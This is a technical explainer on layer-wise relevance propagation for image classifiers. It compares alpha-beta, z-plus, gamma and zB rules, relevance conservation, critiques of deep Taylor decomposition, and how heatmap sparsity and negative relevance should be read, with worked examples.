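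Other constant inputs raise the same issue. Transformers for images divide a picture into patches and add a learned vector, the positional embedding, to mark where each patch belongs. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that these vectors receive 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image classification transformer. A heatmap that leaves them out loses that share of the total.

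### Losses at residual sums

In ConvNeXt-Tiny, neurons whose contributions all have the same sign are a serious problem. The network consists largely of 18 residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the result it computes. Each sum acts as a neuron with just two contributions, and since the hidden values can be positive or negative, both may well have the same sign.

Suppose a neuron's input contributions are −3 and −1. Their sum is −4, but the neuron can still have positive relevance if a negative weight in a higher layer turns that sum into support for the class. Alpha-1-beta-0 passes on nothing because there is no excitatory input. For each unit of relevance, unrepaired alpha-2-beta-1 passes on −0.75 and −0.25, which reverses the sign. The repaired rule passes on 0.75 and 0.25, so the contributions that made the sum negative receive positive relevance.

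Gibaru and Nyiri found that unrepaired alpha-1-beta-0 lost a median of 45% of the score at these sums. This would be only about 3% per block if spread evenly over the 18 blocks, so even a rare failure can add up to a large loss in a deep network. With the repair, both alpha-1-beta-0 and alpha-2-beta-1 conserved the score, although the positive and negative relevances of alpha-2-beta-1 grew very large and offset each other.

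A more direct approach is a separate rule for residual sums. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) divides the relevance at each sum between the block's computation and the skip connection that bypasses it, so that the two parts add up to the original amount. The split can be equal or depend on the two outputs, and in both cases conservation no longer depends on the signs of the contributions.

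### When alpha minus beta is another constant

If every neuron has both kinds of input, setting α − β to a constant C other than 1 multiplies the total relevance by C at every layer, as in the earlier example with 0.9. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) show in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* that for positive C the relevances are then correct up to a common scale factor, which they consider unimportant for drawing heatmaps or ranking features.

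Dividing both weights by C = α − β gives the standard setting that such a heatmap corresponds to, since α/C and β/C differ by exactly 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.5 produces the alpha-2-beta-1 heatmap on a smaller scale, and α = 3 with β = 1 is equivalent to 1.5 and 0.5. Under these conditions, only the ratio β/α affects the heatmap's pattern. If α equals β, C is zero and no rescaling can recover the score. If β is larger than α, the total changes sign at every layer.

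The argument fails if neurons in the same layer pass on different multiples of their relevance. This happens when some of them have inputs of only one kind, since they pass on α or −β times their relevance instead of C times. Skip connections can also make the argument fail, because relevance that takes a shortcut passes through fewer neurons. With C = 0.5, ten neurons in a row reduce the total to about 0.1% and five reduce it to about 3%, so the heatmap would favour short paths without justification. The epsilon rule has a similar defect. Xiong and colleagues note that it doesn't multiply relevance by the same constant at every neuron, so its losses change more than the scale.

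### What a heatmap means when the total is wrong

When the total relevance is preserved, relevance values can be read as shares of the score. Gibaru and Nyiri applied alpha-1-beta-0 to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The median shares were 42% for the animal's head, 22% for the rest of its body, 18% for the background and 17% for the biases.

A region's percentage of the score cannot be determined from the heatmap if relevance is lost during propagation. Suppose 45% of the score is lost, all remaining relevance is positive, and a region holds 20% of what reaches the pixels. That relevance equals 11% of the score, but if all the lost relevance had belonged to the region, its share would be 56%. The heatmap still shows where the remaining relevance went, but the ranking of regions may also be wrong, because they may have lost different proportions.

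A correct total is much weaker evidence than a wrong one. Sarpong and Commey observe that the attribution methods LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all preserve a total but distribute it differently. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents a method for another family of image models, calls this kind of agreement in the total "an accounting property".

Comparing the sum of all relevances with the score is still useful because it takes almost no computation and can expose the failures described here. However, it can miss them when errors at different neurons cancel. Under unrepaired alpha-2-beta-1, a neuron with positive relevance adds to the total if it has no inhibitory inputs and subtracts from it if it has no excitatory ones. Checking that each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it receives, with the bias included, avoids this problem.

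## The positive-only setting, alpha 1 and beta 0

With α = 1 and β = 0, the inhibitory term of the alpha-beta rule disappears:

R_(i from j) = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺) · R_j

Each neuron divides its relevance among only its excitatory inputs. The shares are never negative, so a positive score gives a heatmap without negative values, and no pixel can receive more than the whole score. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give the range as 0 to 1 for relevance as a fraction of the score.

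The setting makes little sense for a negative score. If an output neuron receives contributions of 1 and −4, its logit is −3. The rule assigns all of that −3 to the first input, even though it is the only one that supported the class.

### What the heatmap leaves out

Inhibition still has an indirect effect. It lowers a neuron's activation, so the neuron receives less relevance from the layer above to pass on. But the heatmap does not show where the inhibition came from. A pixel with zero relevance may have played no part in the decision, or it may have only inhibited neurons that supported the class.

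Positive relevance can also mislead. Suppose the score is the sum of two hidden ReLU neurons' activations. Input A contributes 1 to the first neuron and −3 to the second, while input B contributes 1 and 5. Each neuron then has an activation of 2, so the score is 4.

| | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | −2 |
| Input B | 3 | 6 |

Setting A to zero would raise the score to 6, so on balance A counted against the class. Alpha-1-beta-0 still gives A a quarter of the score, because A excited one of the two neurons and the rule ignores A's effect on the other.

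In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that requiring non-negative relevance assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. This assumption may be harmless for a clear photograph of a single object. When the prediction is uncertain, some inputs probably contradict it, and Montavon and colleagues recommend allowing negative relevance in such cases in their 2018 tutorial. Ignoring inhibition also makes the heatmap less sensitive to which class it explains.

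In the 2015 paper, a heatmap is consistent if it is non-negative and adds up to the score. Spreading the score evenly over all pixels meets both conditions, and so does giving all of it to the first pixel. The particular shares that alpha-1-beta-0 uses therefore need some other justification.

### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, arrived at the same shares from a model of human visual attention in which neurons compete to pass a signal down. Their method, excitation backpropagation, amounts to a random walk through the network. The walk starts at the output neuron of a class and moves down one layer at a time. From neuron j it steps to input i with probability

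P(i | j) = x_i · w_ij⁺ / Σ_i x_i · w_ij⁺

If neuron j has contributions of 6, 2 and −4, the walk goes to the first input with probability 3/4, to the second with probability 1/4, and never to the third. The probability of visiting neuron i is the sum, over all neurons j above it, of P(i | j) times the probability of visiting j. Relevance adds up in the same way, so a neuron's relevance under alpha-1-beta-0 is the score times the probability that the walk visits it.

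The equivalence holds under three conditions. Activations must be zero or positive, since otherwise x_i · w_ij⁺ could be negative and would not give a probability. Both methods must also treat special layers the same way. In max-pooling, for example, the walk always moves to the largest input. Finally, the denominator must exclude biases. If a positive bias receives a share of the relevance, as in Bach and colleagues' version of the rule, some relevance never reaches the layer below, whereas the walk continues whenever there is an excitatory input.

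Zhang and colleagues shift the activations by a constant to make them non-negative when the activation function can take negative values, as the hyperbolic tangent does. The shift changes each input's share of the relevance, so the resulting rule is no longer alpha-1-beta-0.

### A Taylor expansion at one neuron

Montavon, Bach and their co-authors derived the rule in a different way. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope at that point times the input's distance from it. A reference point where the function is zero is called a root point. There, the sum of these products approximates the function's value, so the products can serve as relevances. In the 2015 paper's illustration, the function detects buildings, and the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred out.

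Finding a good root point for an entire deep network is a hard optimisation problem, and the network's gradient is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time. For the version that leads to alpha-1-beta-0, it assumes the following about neuron j:

- Its activation function is a ReLU.
- Its inputs x_i are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU layer.
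- Its bias b_j is zero or negative.
- Its relevance equals its activation times a positive constant, R_j = c_j · x_j.

The relevance is then a simple function of the inputs:

R_j = c_j · max(0, Σ_i x_i · w_ij + b_j)

To find a root point, reduce every excitatory input by the same fraction t and leave the inhibitory inputs alone. Let P be the total excitation, Σ_i z_ij⁺. The neuron's total falls from z_j to z_j − t · P, which reaches zero when

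t = z_j / P

For an active neuron, this fraction is above 0 and at most 1, because inhibition and a non-positive bias cannot raise z_j above P. The root point therefore has no negative activations, so it stays within the range a ReLU layer can produce.

The neuron remains active until it reaches the root point, and along the way R_j has a constant slope of c_j · w_ij with respect to input i. An excitatory input moves by t · x_i, so its first-order term is

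c_j · w_ij · t · x_i = c_j · z_ij⁺ · z_j / P = (z_ij⁺ / P) · R_j

The last step uses R_j = c_j · z_j. The inhibitory inputs have not moved, so their terms are zero. This gives the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which the 2015 paper calls the z-plus rule. The z-plus rule sorts inputs by the sign of their weights, though, so the two rules are sure to agree only when the inputs are non-negative and both rules treat the bias in the same way.

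With contributions of 6, 2 and −4, no bias and c_j = 1, the total is 4 and t is 1/2. Halving the excitatory inputs lowers their contributions from 6 and 2 to 3 and 1, which the inhibition of −4 cancels. The messages are the sizes of these reductions, also 3 and 1. Each message therefore measures how much of the neuron's total is lost through one input when all the excitatory inputs shrink by the same factor until the neuron switches off.

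The inhibitory input gets no relevance because the procedure holds it fixed. Shrinking all inputs together would lead to a root point at zero and give the basic rule. More generally, if the inputs move in proportion to some numbers v_i, the same steps give

R_(i from j) = v_i · w_ij / (Σ_i v_i · w_ij) · R_j

Choosing a rule means choosing the direction in which to search for a root point. Samek and colleagues object to the basic rule's root point because it is far from the actual activations and is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The z-plus root is closer, especially when inhibition nearly cancels excitation. For contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9, the excitatory inputs need to shrink by only 1.25% to reach it.

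The condition on the bias matters too. A neuron with contributions of 6, 2 and −1 and a bias of 2 would still have a total of 1 if its excitatory inputs were removed, so this path contains no root point. Many trained networks have positive biases. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues treated these as additional inputs that receive a share of the relevance. In their 2018 tutorial, they recommended keeping biases at zero or below during training.

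### From one neuron to the whole network

The assumption that relevance is activation times a constant is exact at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the constant is 1. For a hidden neuron j that receives relevance from neurons k above it, the z-plus rule gives

R_j = x_j · c_j, with c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · R_k / (Σ_j x_j · w_jk⁺)

This has the right form, and c_j is never negative. But c_j is not constant, because the activations of j's layer appear in the denominators and also affect each R_k. Montavon and colleagues argue that c_j is nearly constant, since any one activation affects it only through two nested sums that dilute its influence. If so, the same expansion can be repeated layer by layer to the bottom of the network.

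The dilution argument for this approximation is plausible when one activation among thousands changes. But the search for a root point changes all of a neuron's excitatory inputs at once, by half in the example above. Those inputs also feed other neurons in the same layer, whose activations help determine c_j, so the combined effect can be large even if each input matters little.

In the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues used a network with two detection layers of 400 neurons each to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They trained a separate model to predict the relevance of neurons from the activations below and the relevance above, instead of assuming a constant. The resulting heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the constant approximation. This is mildly reassuring, but the network was tiny compared with VGG-16.

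### Objections to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory breaks its own assumptions and allows almost any explanation.

One objection is that the root point may be too far from the input for the expansion to be exact. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. For a single neuron with constant c_j, the z-plus root meets this requirement because it lies at the edge of the region where the neuron is active. But c_j depends on the layers above. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the allowed region for a layer's root point is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. Expanding one layer at a time therefore does not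 avoid the small regions that make it difficult to expand the whole network at once.

The propagation rules do not constrain root points to these regions. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the root points for a random network with three layers of ten neurons and non-positive biases, using 1,000 random inputs. Under each of the four rules they tried, including z-plus, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. Some produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain that output. The network was untrained, so the test shows that the rules can fail but not how often they fail in a real image classifier.

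A second objection is that the theory allows too many choices of root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to the gradient times the distance between the input and its root point. With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. Any improvement must therefore come from root points that move with the input. The relevance then also depends on how they move, which the theory hardly restricts. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

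The z-plus root moves because t = z_j / P changes with the activations. The same ratio appears in the c of the layer below, so treating c as constant ignores this movement. The z-plus rule therefore only approximates the layer-by-layer expansion.

At a single neuron, alpha-2-beta-1 can also have a root point, although Samek and colleagues list alpha-1-beta-0 as the only alpha-beta setting that fits the deep Taylor framework. For example, a neuron might receive contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9 and have a relevance of 0.1. Reducing the excitatory inputs by 2.5% and the inhibitory one by about 1.3% brings excitation and inhibition to 7.8 each, so the neuron switches off. The first-order terms are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.1, exactly the messages of alpha-2-beta-1. When inhibition is less than half the excitation, this root point would need negative activations, so the framework does exclude alpha-2-beta-1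 as a general rule. Where both root points exist, though, the only reason to prefer the z-plus one is the requirement that relevance be non-negative, which is an assumption about the model.

Sixt and Landgraf also criticise the condition on biases, which was meant to make zero a valid root point. If every bias is −1, the score and the gradient are both zero at that point, so it lies in a different region from any input with a positive score. This is a bigger problem for the basic rule than for z-plus, which uses a different root point.

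Samek and colleagues' defence of the framework predates this critique. It relies on the dilution argument and on choosing root points that suit the possible inputs of each layer, such as non-negative activations after a ReLU. That requirement narrows the choice of root points but still leaves many. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors in the only way that satisfies four axioms. The objections seem strong enough to rule out citing deep Taylor decomposition as proof that a heatmap is reliable. They do not undermine the single-neuron derivation, which still gives a clear account of what each message measures if c_j is constant.

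### The gamma rule and its limit

The gamma rule reduces the influence of inhibition without removing it. It adds γ times each excitatory contribution to the basic rule, with γ zero or positive:

R_(i from j) = (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / (Σ_i (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺)) · R_j

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. To see what happens as γ grows, divide the numerator and denominator by γ:

R_(i from j) = (z_ij / γ + z_ij⁺) / (Σ_i z_ij / γ + Σ_i z_ij⁺) · R_j

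As γ grows, the terms divided by γ shrink to zero, which leaves z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺, the share under alpha-1-beta-0. The table shows the messages for a neuron with a relevance of 1.

| γ | Contributions 6, 2, −4 | Contributions 6, 2, −7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50, 0.50, −1.00 | 60, 20, −79 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.33, −0.33 | 1.48, 0.49, −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.79, 0.26, −0.05 | 0.82, 0.27, −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.005 | 0.76, 0.25, −0.01 |
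| limit | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

The speed of convergence follows from the same formula. Let r again be inhibition as a fraction of excitation. Without a bias, the gamma rule is an alpha-beta rule whose β differs from neuron to neuron:

β_j = r / (1 + γ − r)

For an active ReLU neuron, r is below 1, so β_j is below 1/γ. With γ = 10, the inhibitory inputs together receive less than a tenth of the neuron's relevance in magnitude, even when the contributions nearly cancel. β_j also shrinks as inhibition weakens. At r = 0.01 and γ = 1, β_j is about 0.005, whereas alpha-2-beta-1 still uses a fixed β of 1.

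The proof holds only for neurons with at least one excitatory input, because without one the denominator also shrinks to zero after the division by γ. If a neuron has only inhibitory inputs, its messages are those of the basic rule for every γ, and the limit is the repaired version of alpha-1-beta-0. If the denominator includes the bias, a negative bias drops out in the limit, while a positive one keeps its share of the relevance.

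The gamma rule finds its root point by shrinking all of a neuron's inputs, with the excitatory ones moving 1 + γ times as fast as the inhibitory ones. As γ grows, the inhibitory inputs barely move before the neuron's output reaches zero, and the path approaches the one that gives the z-plus rule.

### Why pixels need another rule

The z-plus derivation assumes non-negative inputs, but networks often receive pixels with an average value subtracted, so many are negative. Suppose two pixels have values of −1 and 1.1, each with a weight of 2. The z-plus rule treats both as excitatory because their weights are positive. It divides the products, −2 and 2.2, by their sum, 0.2, so a neuron with a relevance of 1 sends messages of −10 and 11, and the rule again produces negative relevance and exploding messages. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping at a convolutional layer, which gives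 a coarser map.

The alpha-beta rule sorts by the sign of the contribution, which keeps the messages between 0 and 1. However, a pixel whose value is zero still gets no relevance, and after subtracting the mean, zero represents an average shade. In the digit experiments of 2015, black was −0.5 and white was 1.5. A grey pixel with a value of 0 and a positive weight makes the neuron more active than a black one would, yet it gets no relevance. Recoding the pixels to run from 0 to 2 and adjusting the biases would leave every score unchanged but would alter the heatmap.

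For pixels, Montavon and colleagues therefore derive a separate rule from a different path to the root point. Let l_i and h_i be the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, with l_i at or below zero and h_i at or above it. Each pixel moves toward the value that most suppresses the neuron, which is l_i if its weight is positive and h_i if its weight is negative. Dividing relevance in proportion to the first-order terms gives the zB rule, named after the box of allowed pixel values. The message to pixel i is proportional to

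(x_i − l_i) · w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) · w_ij⁻

where w_ij⁺ and w_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Both products are zero or positive, so the heatmap stays non-negative. Only the distances from the two limits matter, which removes the dependence on where the coding places zero. The grey pixel now counts as 0.5 above black.

If the inputs have no limits, the nearest root point lies in the direction of the weights. Setting v_i = w_ij in the general formula gives messages proportional to w_ij², which the 2015 paper calls the w² rule. Under this rule, a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image, and the pixel values affect only the amount it divides. In the digit experiment with a single hidden layer, Montavon and colleagues found that the w² heatmaps were blurred and did not quite line up with the digits. The zB heatmaps were also blurred, but they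 covered the whole digit and matched its position.

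## How a larger beta changes sparsity and adds negative relevance

Raising β above zero gives inhibitory inputs negative relevance, which adds blue to the heatmap. It also changes the red areas, because many pixels excite some neurons and inhibit others, so their positive and negative messages partly cancel. Papers on LRP usually describe the result as a sparser heatmap, but that description is partly doubtful, and most of the evidence for it comes from looking at heatmaps.

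### Sparsity and sharpness

A heatmap is sparse if a few pixels hold most of the relevance. One common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the n pixels by the absolute size of their relevance, from the smallest, a_1, to the largest, a_n. The index is then

G = 2 · Σ_k k · a_k / (n · Σ_k a_k) − (n + 1) / n

It is 0 if all n pixels hold the same amount and 1 − 1/n if a single pixel holds everything. Multiplying every relevance by the same constant doesn't change it, which is useful here because a larger β also makes the relevances larger.

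Sharpness, unlike sparsity, depends on how abruptly relevance changes from one pixel to the next. The Gini index doesn't measure it, because shuffling the pixels would leave the index unchanged. A heatmap that traces every edge of a photograph in thin lines looks sharp, but it may spread relevance over much of the image. A heatmap with only a blurred spot on a cat's ear is sparse but not sharp. The colour scale affects how sharp and how sparse a heatmap looks, since a heatmap scaled to its largest value looks nearly empty if one pixel is extreme.

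### Cancellation at shared inputs

Suppose two hidden neurons each have a relevance of 1. The first receives contributions of 2 from input A, 2 from B and −1 from D. The second receives 4 from C and −1 from B. B excites the first neuron and inhibits the second, as in the earlier example of cancellation.

Under alpha-1-beta-0, the first neuron sends 0.5 each to A and B, and the second sends 1 to C. Under alpha-2-beta-1, the first neuron sends 1 to A, 1 to B and −1 to D, while the second sends 2 to C and −1 to B. The two messages to B cancel, so an input that held a quarter of the relevance now holds none. For any β, the four relevances are

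A: (1 + β) / 2

B: (1 − β) / 2

C: 1 + β

D: −β

The table gives the Gini index twice, once for the positive relevance alone (with negative values set to zero) and once for the absolute values.

| β | A | B | C | D | Gini, positive only | Gini, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
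| 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5 | −4 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

As β rises to 1, the relevance of the purely excitatory inputs A and C grows while that of B shrinks, so the positive relevance becomes more concentrated. After that, B has no positive relevance, and the first index stops rising. The second index has the same value at β = 1 as at β = 0, because D has replaced B, but it is clearly lower at β = 4.

A larger β therefore makes this heatmap sparser only if blue pixels are ignored. Someone who looks only for red will see fewer marked inputs, but the number of inputs with some relevance has not fallen. At β = 4 the relevances still add up to 2, with a positive total of 7.5 and a negative total of −5.5. As β grows further, the ratio between the sizes of these totals approaches 1. This is a reason to expect noisy heatmaps at very large β, with strong red and blue that nearly offset each other.

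Cancellation can affect some parts of an image more than others. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, the study of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, argues that a network detecting the disease has to weigh damaged tissue against healthy tissue, and that neurons in higher layers cover regions large enough to contain both. With β above zero, damaged tissue close to healthy tissue therefore loses relevance, and small damaged structures may lose the most.

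At a single neuron with positive relevance, a larger β raises the relevance of every excitatory input, so the loss has to come from neighbouring neurons whose relevance is negative. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has one excitatory input, which detects damage, and one inhibitory input, which detects healthy tissue. Both detectors have some inhibitory inputs of their own. One voxel (a 3D pixel) inside the damaged area supplies half the damage detector's excitation. A voxel on the border supplies the other half, and also half the healthy-tissue detector's excitation.

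With β = 0, the healthy-tissue detector has no relevance and both voxels get 0.5. With β = 1, the damage detector has a relevance of 2 and the healthy-tissue detector −1. The inner voxel gets 2. The border voxel gets 2 from the damage detector and −1 from the healthy-tissue detector, so it ends up with 1, half as much as the inner voxel. A structure only a few voxels wide is almost all border, so the worry about small structures seems reasonable.

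### Heatmaps of photographs and digits

The 2015 experiments that introduced LRP applied alpha-2-beta-1 and two versions of the epsilon rule to an ImageNet classifier. The heatmaps marked a rooster's comb and parts of its feathers. For a tabby cat, they marked the fur but also the road under the cat, which has a similar colour and texture. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while ε = 100 gave less detail and less negative relevance. The alpha-2-beta-1 heatmaps were mostly positive. The experiments cannot show the effect of changing β because they tested only one value.

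In their 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues compared alpha-beta heatmaps with those of their own positive-only rules, using digit detectors and two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogLeNet. Alpha-2-beta-1 performed well on CaffeNet. On GoogLeNet its heatmaps tended to be too sparse, and on the digits it produced a lot of negative relevance, some of it in the black areas of the image. The positive-only heatmaps looked similar in all cases and covered the whole object.

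These verdicts come from looking at the heatmaps, and the paper gives no figure for sparsity. It also calls the LRP heatmaps, including those from the epsilon rule, "sharper", and notes that they showed less of the grid pattern that the first layer can leave when its filters move several pixels at a time. The LRP heatmaps assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. The paper leaves the reason for these advantages to future work.

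The comparison does not isolate the effect of β either. The positive-only heatmaps used the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the zB rule at the pixels, whereas the LRP heatmaps of the digits used one rule throughout. This difference affects the black areas. With black coded as −0.5, a black pixel with a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and alpha-2-beta-1 gives it negative relevance whenever the neuron above has positive relevance for the class. This is defensible, because a stroke at that pixel would have increased the neuron's input, and there was none. But recoding black as 0 would leave the black pixels with no relevance, so at least some of the blue in the LRP heatmaps comes from the coding.

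Depth may explain why the same setting suits CaffeNet but gives explanations that are too sparse on GoogLeNet. With each additional layer, positive and negative messages can cancel further, and the absolute amounts of relevance can also grow. In their 2018 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues mention GoogLeNet's greater depth when they report that alpha-1-beta-0 was more stable on that network. But the two networks differ in much more than depth, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

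Based on this experience, the tutorial recommends starting with the positive-only rules and switching the hidden layers to alpha-2-beta-1 if the explanation needs negative relevance or the heatmaps are too diffuse. If neither setting is satisfactory, it recommends trying a wider range of rules and choosing among them with a perturbation test.

The second reason for switching, a diffuse heatmap, calls for some caution. A heatmap can be diffuse because the rule spreads relevance too widely, but also because the classifier really does use many pixels, as it might for a texture or a landscape. Raising β would make the red part more compact in either case. The tutorial also names a cause unrelated to β. LRP tends to pass relevance to too many neurons in networks with many fully connected layers, so the tutorial recommends keeping the number of such layers low. Its advice against positive biases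 helps too, since negative biases leave fewer neurons active and make the relevance easier to separate. This advice only helps someone who can still choose or train the network.

### A measurement below zero

Gibaru and Nyiri measured how concentrated relevance is, though in hidden channels instead of pixels and for values of β at or below zero. Their activity-dependent rule sets each neuron's α between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a β between −1 and 0. A channel is the set of neurons in a convolutional layer that share the same weights and so detect the same pattern at different positions. On the 200 photographs of cats and dogs, they counted how many channels of VGG-16 it takes to carry half of the relevance that ends up on the animal's head.

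| | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Activity-dependent rule, β from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels needed in the last convolutional layer, of 512 | 24 | 31 |
| Channels needed three layers lower, of 512 | 65 | 87 |
| Head's share of the pixel relevance | 51% | 46% |

All figures are medians. Moving β below zero spread the relevance over about 30% more channels and moved some of it away from the head. This is consistent with how the rule works, because a negative β gives positive relevance to inhibitory inputs, so more inputs share the same amount. However, the weights differ from neuron to neuron, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of β. It also does not show that the trend continues above zero, where negative relevance appears and the absolute Gini index did not rise in the four-input example.

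### Several values of beta on brain scans

The study of Alzheimer's disease compared five values of β (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) on the same network. The network had four convolutional blocks and correctly classified about 88% of the test scans as coming from a patient or a healthy person. The study reports that the average heatmaps looked alike at β = 0, 0.5 and 1 but became sparser as β rose.

This is again a judgement by eye, and the colour scale limited what could be seen. The scale ran from the median of the average patient's heatmap to the 99.5th percentile, and everything below the median was black. Strongly negative voxels therefore looked the same as voxels with hardly any relevance. The upper part of the distribution looked sparser, and this part corresponds more closely to the positive-only column of the four-input table than to the absolute column.

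The study also measured how much the ten most relevant brain regions overlapped between β settings. The overlap was strongest when regions were ranked by total relevance, weaker for relevance per voxel, and unstable for the ratio between patients and healthy people. The ratio is probably unstable because a high β leaves very little relevance in the scans of healthy people, which makes the denominator tiny. A stable ranking by total relevance doesn't necessarily mean that the heatmaps are similar. Total relevance depends heavily on a region's size, so large regions can stay near the top even if the heatmaps differ in detail.

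The other measurement concerned the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. If the heatmaps reflect this damage, patients with a smaller hippocampus should have more relevance there, so volume and relevance should correlate negatively. The correlations for the patients whom the network classified correctly were as follows.

| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with hippocampal volume | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

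Squaring these values shows that hippocampal volume accounts for about 31% of the variation in relevance at β = 0 and 13% at β = 1. The difference between β = 0 and β = 0.25 is negligible, so a little inhibition did not noticeably weaken the relationship. The study concludes that β values near zero are more biologically meaningful and uses β = 0 for its main results.

The drop is consistent with small structures losing relevance to their healthy surroundings, but it may have a simpler cause. The study summed the voxel values in each region, so at higher β any negative voxels in the hippocampus subtract from the positive ones. The total can then follow the volume less closely even if the positive voxels still mark the damage. Also, the correlation compares a heatmap with one known sign of the disease. A network may use other signs, in which case an accurate explanation would correlate weakly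 with hippocampal volume. The result is a good reason to prefer a small β when looking for localised damage, but a weaker reason to think that a small β describes the network better.

### Whether negative pixels are evidence against the class

Along a path from the logit to a pixel, relevance keeps its sign at each excitatory connection and changes sign at each inhibitory one. For a positive logit and β above zero, a path with one inhibitory connection therefore brings negative relevance to the pixel, and a path with two brings positive relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the general result for any rule with signed shares. Tracing these signs is a way to test the usual reading of a blue pixel, which is that it counts against the class.

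So far this supports the usual reading. In the urban scene classifier, the concrete wall inhibited the foliage neuron. Its path has two inhibitory connections, so it rightly counts in favour of the class. In a ReLU network, each path has the same sign under alpha-2-beta-1 as under the basic rule.

A pixel's relevance is the sum of the contributions from all its paths through the network, so its sign depends on the sizes of those contributions as well as their signs. The alpha-beta rule gives each contribution the right sign, but because it fixes the balance between excitation and inhibition in advance, it can still give the sum the wrong one.

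In the four-input example, both neurons have an activation of 3. If the score is one third of their sum, each neuron gets a relevance of 1. Setting B to zero would lower the first neuron's activation by 2 and raise the second's by 1, so the score would fall by 1/3. On balance, B therefore supports the class, and the basic rule gives it a relevance of exactly 1/3. Alpha-1-beta-0 gives it 0.5 and alpha-2-beta-1 gives it 0. With β = 4 it gets −1.5, so it would appear in strong blue even though removing it would lower the score.

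Alpha-2-beta-1 can produce the same error. Suppose the first neuron receives 3 from A, 1 from B and −1 from D, and the second receives 3.5 from C and −0.5 from B. The activations are still 3 and 3, and removing B would still lower the score, this time by 1/6. But B supplies only a quarter of the first neuron's excitation and all of the second neuron's inhibition, so its relevance is 2 · 1/4 − 1 = −0.5.

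Alpha-2-beta-1 is more accurate for input D, which only inhibits. Removing D would raise the score by 1/3, and the rule gives it a relevance of −1, which has the right sign but is three times the right size. The rule exaggerates D's effect because inhibition is weak in this example. In the original version, inhibition is a quarter of the excitation at each neuron, which corresponds to β = 1/3 under the basic rule, whereas alpha-2-beta-1 sets β to 1.

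There is some direct evidence, at least for digits, that negative relevance can mark pixels that count against a class. The original LRP experiments computed heatmaps for the class "8" on images of a handwritten 3, then inverted the most negative pixels first. Once a certain fraction of the pixels had been inverted, the network classified the images as an 8. With images of a 4 and heatmaps for "9", the score for "9" rose only moderately, and the altered digits looked like a noisy blob on a stick. These heatmaps came from the basic rule, which keeps the balance of positive and negative contributions found in the network, so the result may not hold for a rule that gives them fixed weights.

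The amount of negative relevance is even harder to interpret than its sign. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the negative share of the absolute pixel relevance on VGG-16, averaged over the 200 Imagenette photographs. They tested the familiar rules and one version of their own method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation. This method starts from the relevance flow of alpha-1-beta-0 and adds the inhibitory contributions as counter-evidence on the same scale. Among the flows that conserve relevance at every neuron, it then looks for the one closest to this mixture. A weight λ has the same role as β, but the method balances excitation and inhibition over the whole network instead of neuron by neuron.

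| Rule | Negative share of pixel relevance |
|---|---|
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0% |
| Sinkhorn propagation, λ = 1 | 2% |
| Alpha-2-beta-1, repaired | 20% |
| Basic rule | 50% |

Every row used the same network, photographs and explained classes, so a statement such as "a fifth of the evidence was against the class" would describe the rule at least as much as the classifier. The 20% is less than the third that alpha-2-beta-1 assigns to inhibitory inputs at a single neuron, so much of the positive and negative relevance must have cancelled on the way down through the network. The remaining blue is the negative relevance left after this cancellation, and its amount depends on β.

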